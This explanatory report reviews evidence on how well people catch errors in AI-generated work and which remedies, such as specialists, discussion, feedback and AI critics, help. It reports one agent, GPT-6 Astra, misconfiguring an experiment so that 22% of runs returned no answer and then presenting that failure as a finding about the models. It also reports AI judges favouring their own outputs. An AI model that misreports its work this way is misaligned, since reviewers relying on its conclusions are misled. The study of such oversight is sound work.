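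Even the strongest models still produce work that needs a reliable check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. In an earlier round of these tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that limited the length of the models' output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who relied on the written conclusion could easily have missed the mistake in the set-up.

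Disguising who wrote an output can make an AI judge favour its own work less. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025) reports that some small changes to the text made judges more accurate, although others did not. An organisation can also choose a judge from a different model family. In *IdeaScientist*'s tests, Qwen3.6-27B showed almost no preference for its own family and agreed with the other judges about as well as Claude 4.8 did.

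### More time, shorter sessions and specialists

Extra time alone does little to prevent errors. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question and could search online, yet the clinician used as the human benchmark still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Participants in *Confirmation bias* gained little from about 20 minutes of research. Time probably helps most when reviewers use it for a check that could prove the output wrong.

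Telling reviewers that a model is unreliable may not help much either. For the last 170 medical questions, the researchers told clinicians that the model was right only 20% of the time. One clinician then agreed with the model less often (58%, down from 69%) and with the official answers more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians' agreement rates, taken together, hardly changed.

Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which is a reason to try shorter sessions. But the test did not compare people who took breaks with people who didn't, so it can't show whether rest would restore their attention.

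The evidence for specialists is stronger, though still uneven. In *FindTheFlaws*, experts caught 82% to 90% of the faulty sentences about law, Lojban and surgery. In *Confirmation bias*, which covered similar subjects, people without that expertise corrected 37.5% of the model's wrong answers. The gap overstates the benefit of expertise, because the experts examined one sentence at a time and the researchers left out sentences that the expert labellers disagreed on. Experienced programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were no better than beginners at judging assertions.

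Specialists may also do better if they discuss their verdicts. Baig and colleagues had researchers score proposals alone, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Agreement with other researchers rose from 53% before the discussion to 68% among verdicts given with strong confidence afterwards. Some of that rise came from dropping the less confident verdicts, and agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. But discussion corrected some simple mistakes, such as when one researcher had misread a proposal.

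### Which remedies work on errors?

Some of the clearest improvements in human judgement come from experiments on recognising AI-generated work. There is weaker evidence that the same remedies help people find errors.

| Remedy | Purpose | Evidence on errors | Evidence on provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Measure the catch rate | Reveal misses, but their lasting effect on reviewers is uncertain | Items of known origin measure detection in the same way |
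| Feedback | Raise the catch rate | Promising in coding, though practice may have helped | Improved recognition of AI text |
| Training on typical features | Raise the catch rate | Not tested in these experiments | About doubled accuracy on AI faces |
| More time | Raise the catch rate | Little benefit shown from time alone | Improved recognition of AI images |
| Specialists | Raise the catch rate | Often better, but not always | People experienced with AI writing did very well |
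| AI critics | Raise the catch rate | Helped people find flaws in summaries | Not tested in these experiments |
| External tests | Replace inspection | Work for the property they test | Automated detectors can replace the reader |

The success of training people to spot AI faces is a poor guide to how well training could help them find errors. All the faces in each programme came from a single generator, so they shared features that people could learn. Errors such as a wrong dosage and a misquoted judgment don't look alike. Training could instead teach reviewers to work out what would prove an output wrong and then look for it, as the more successful participants did in the coding experiment.
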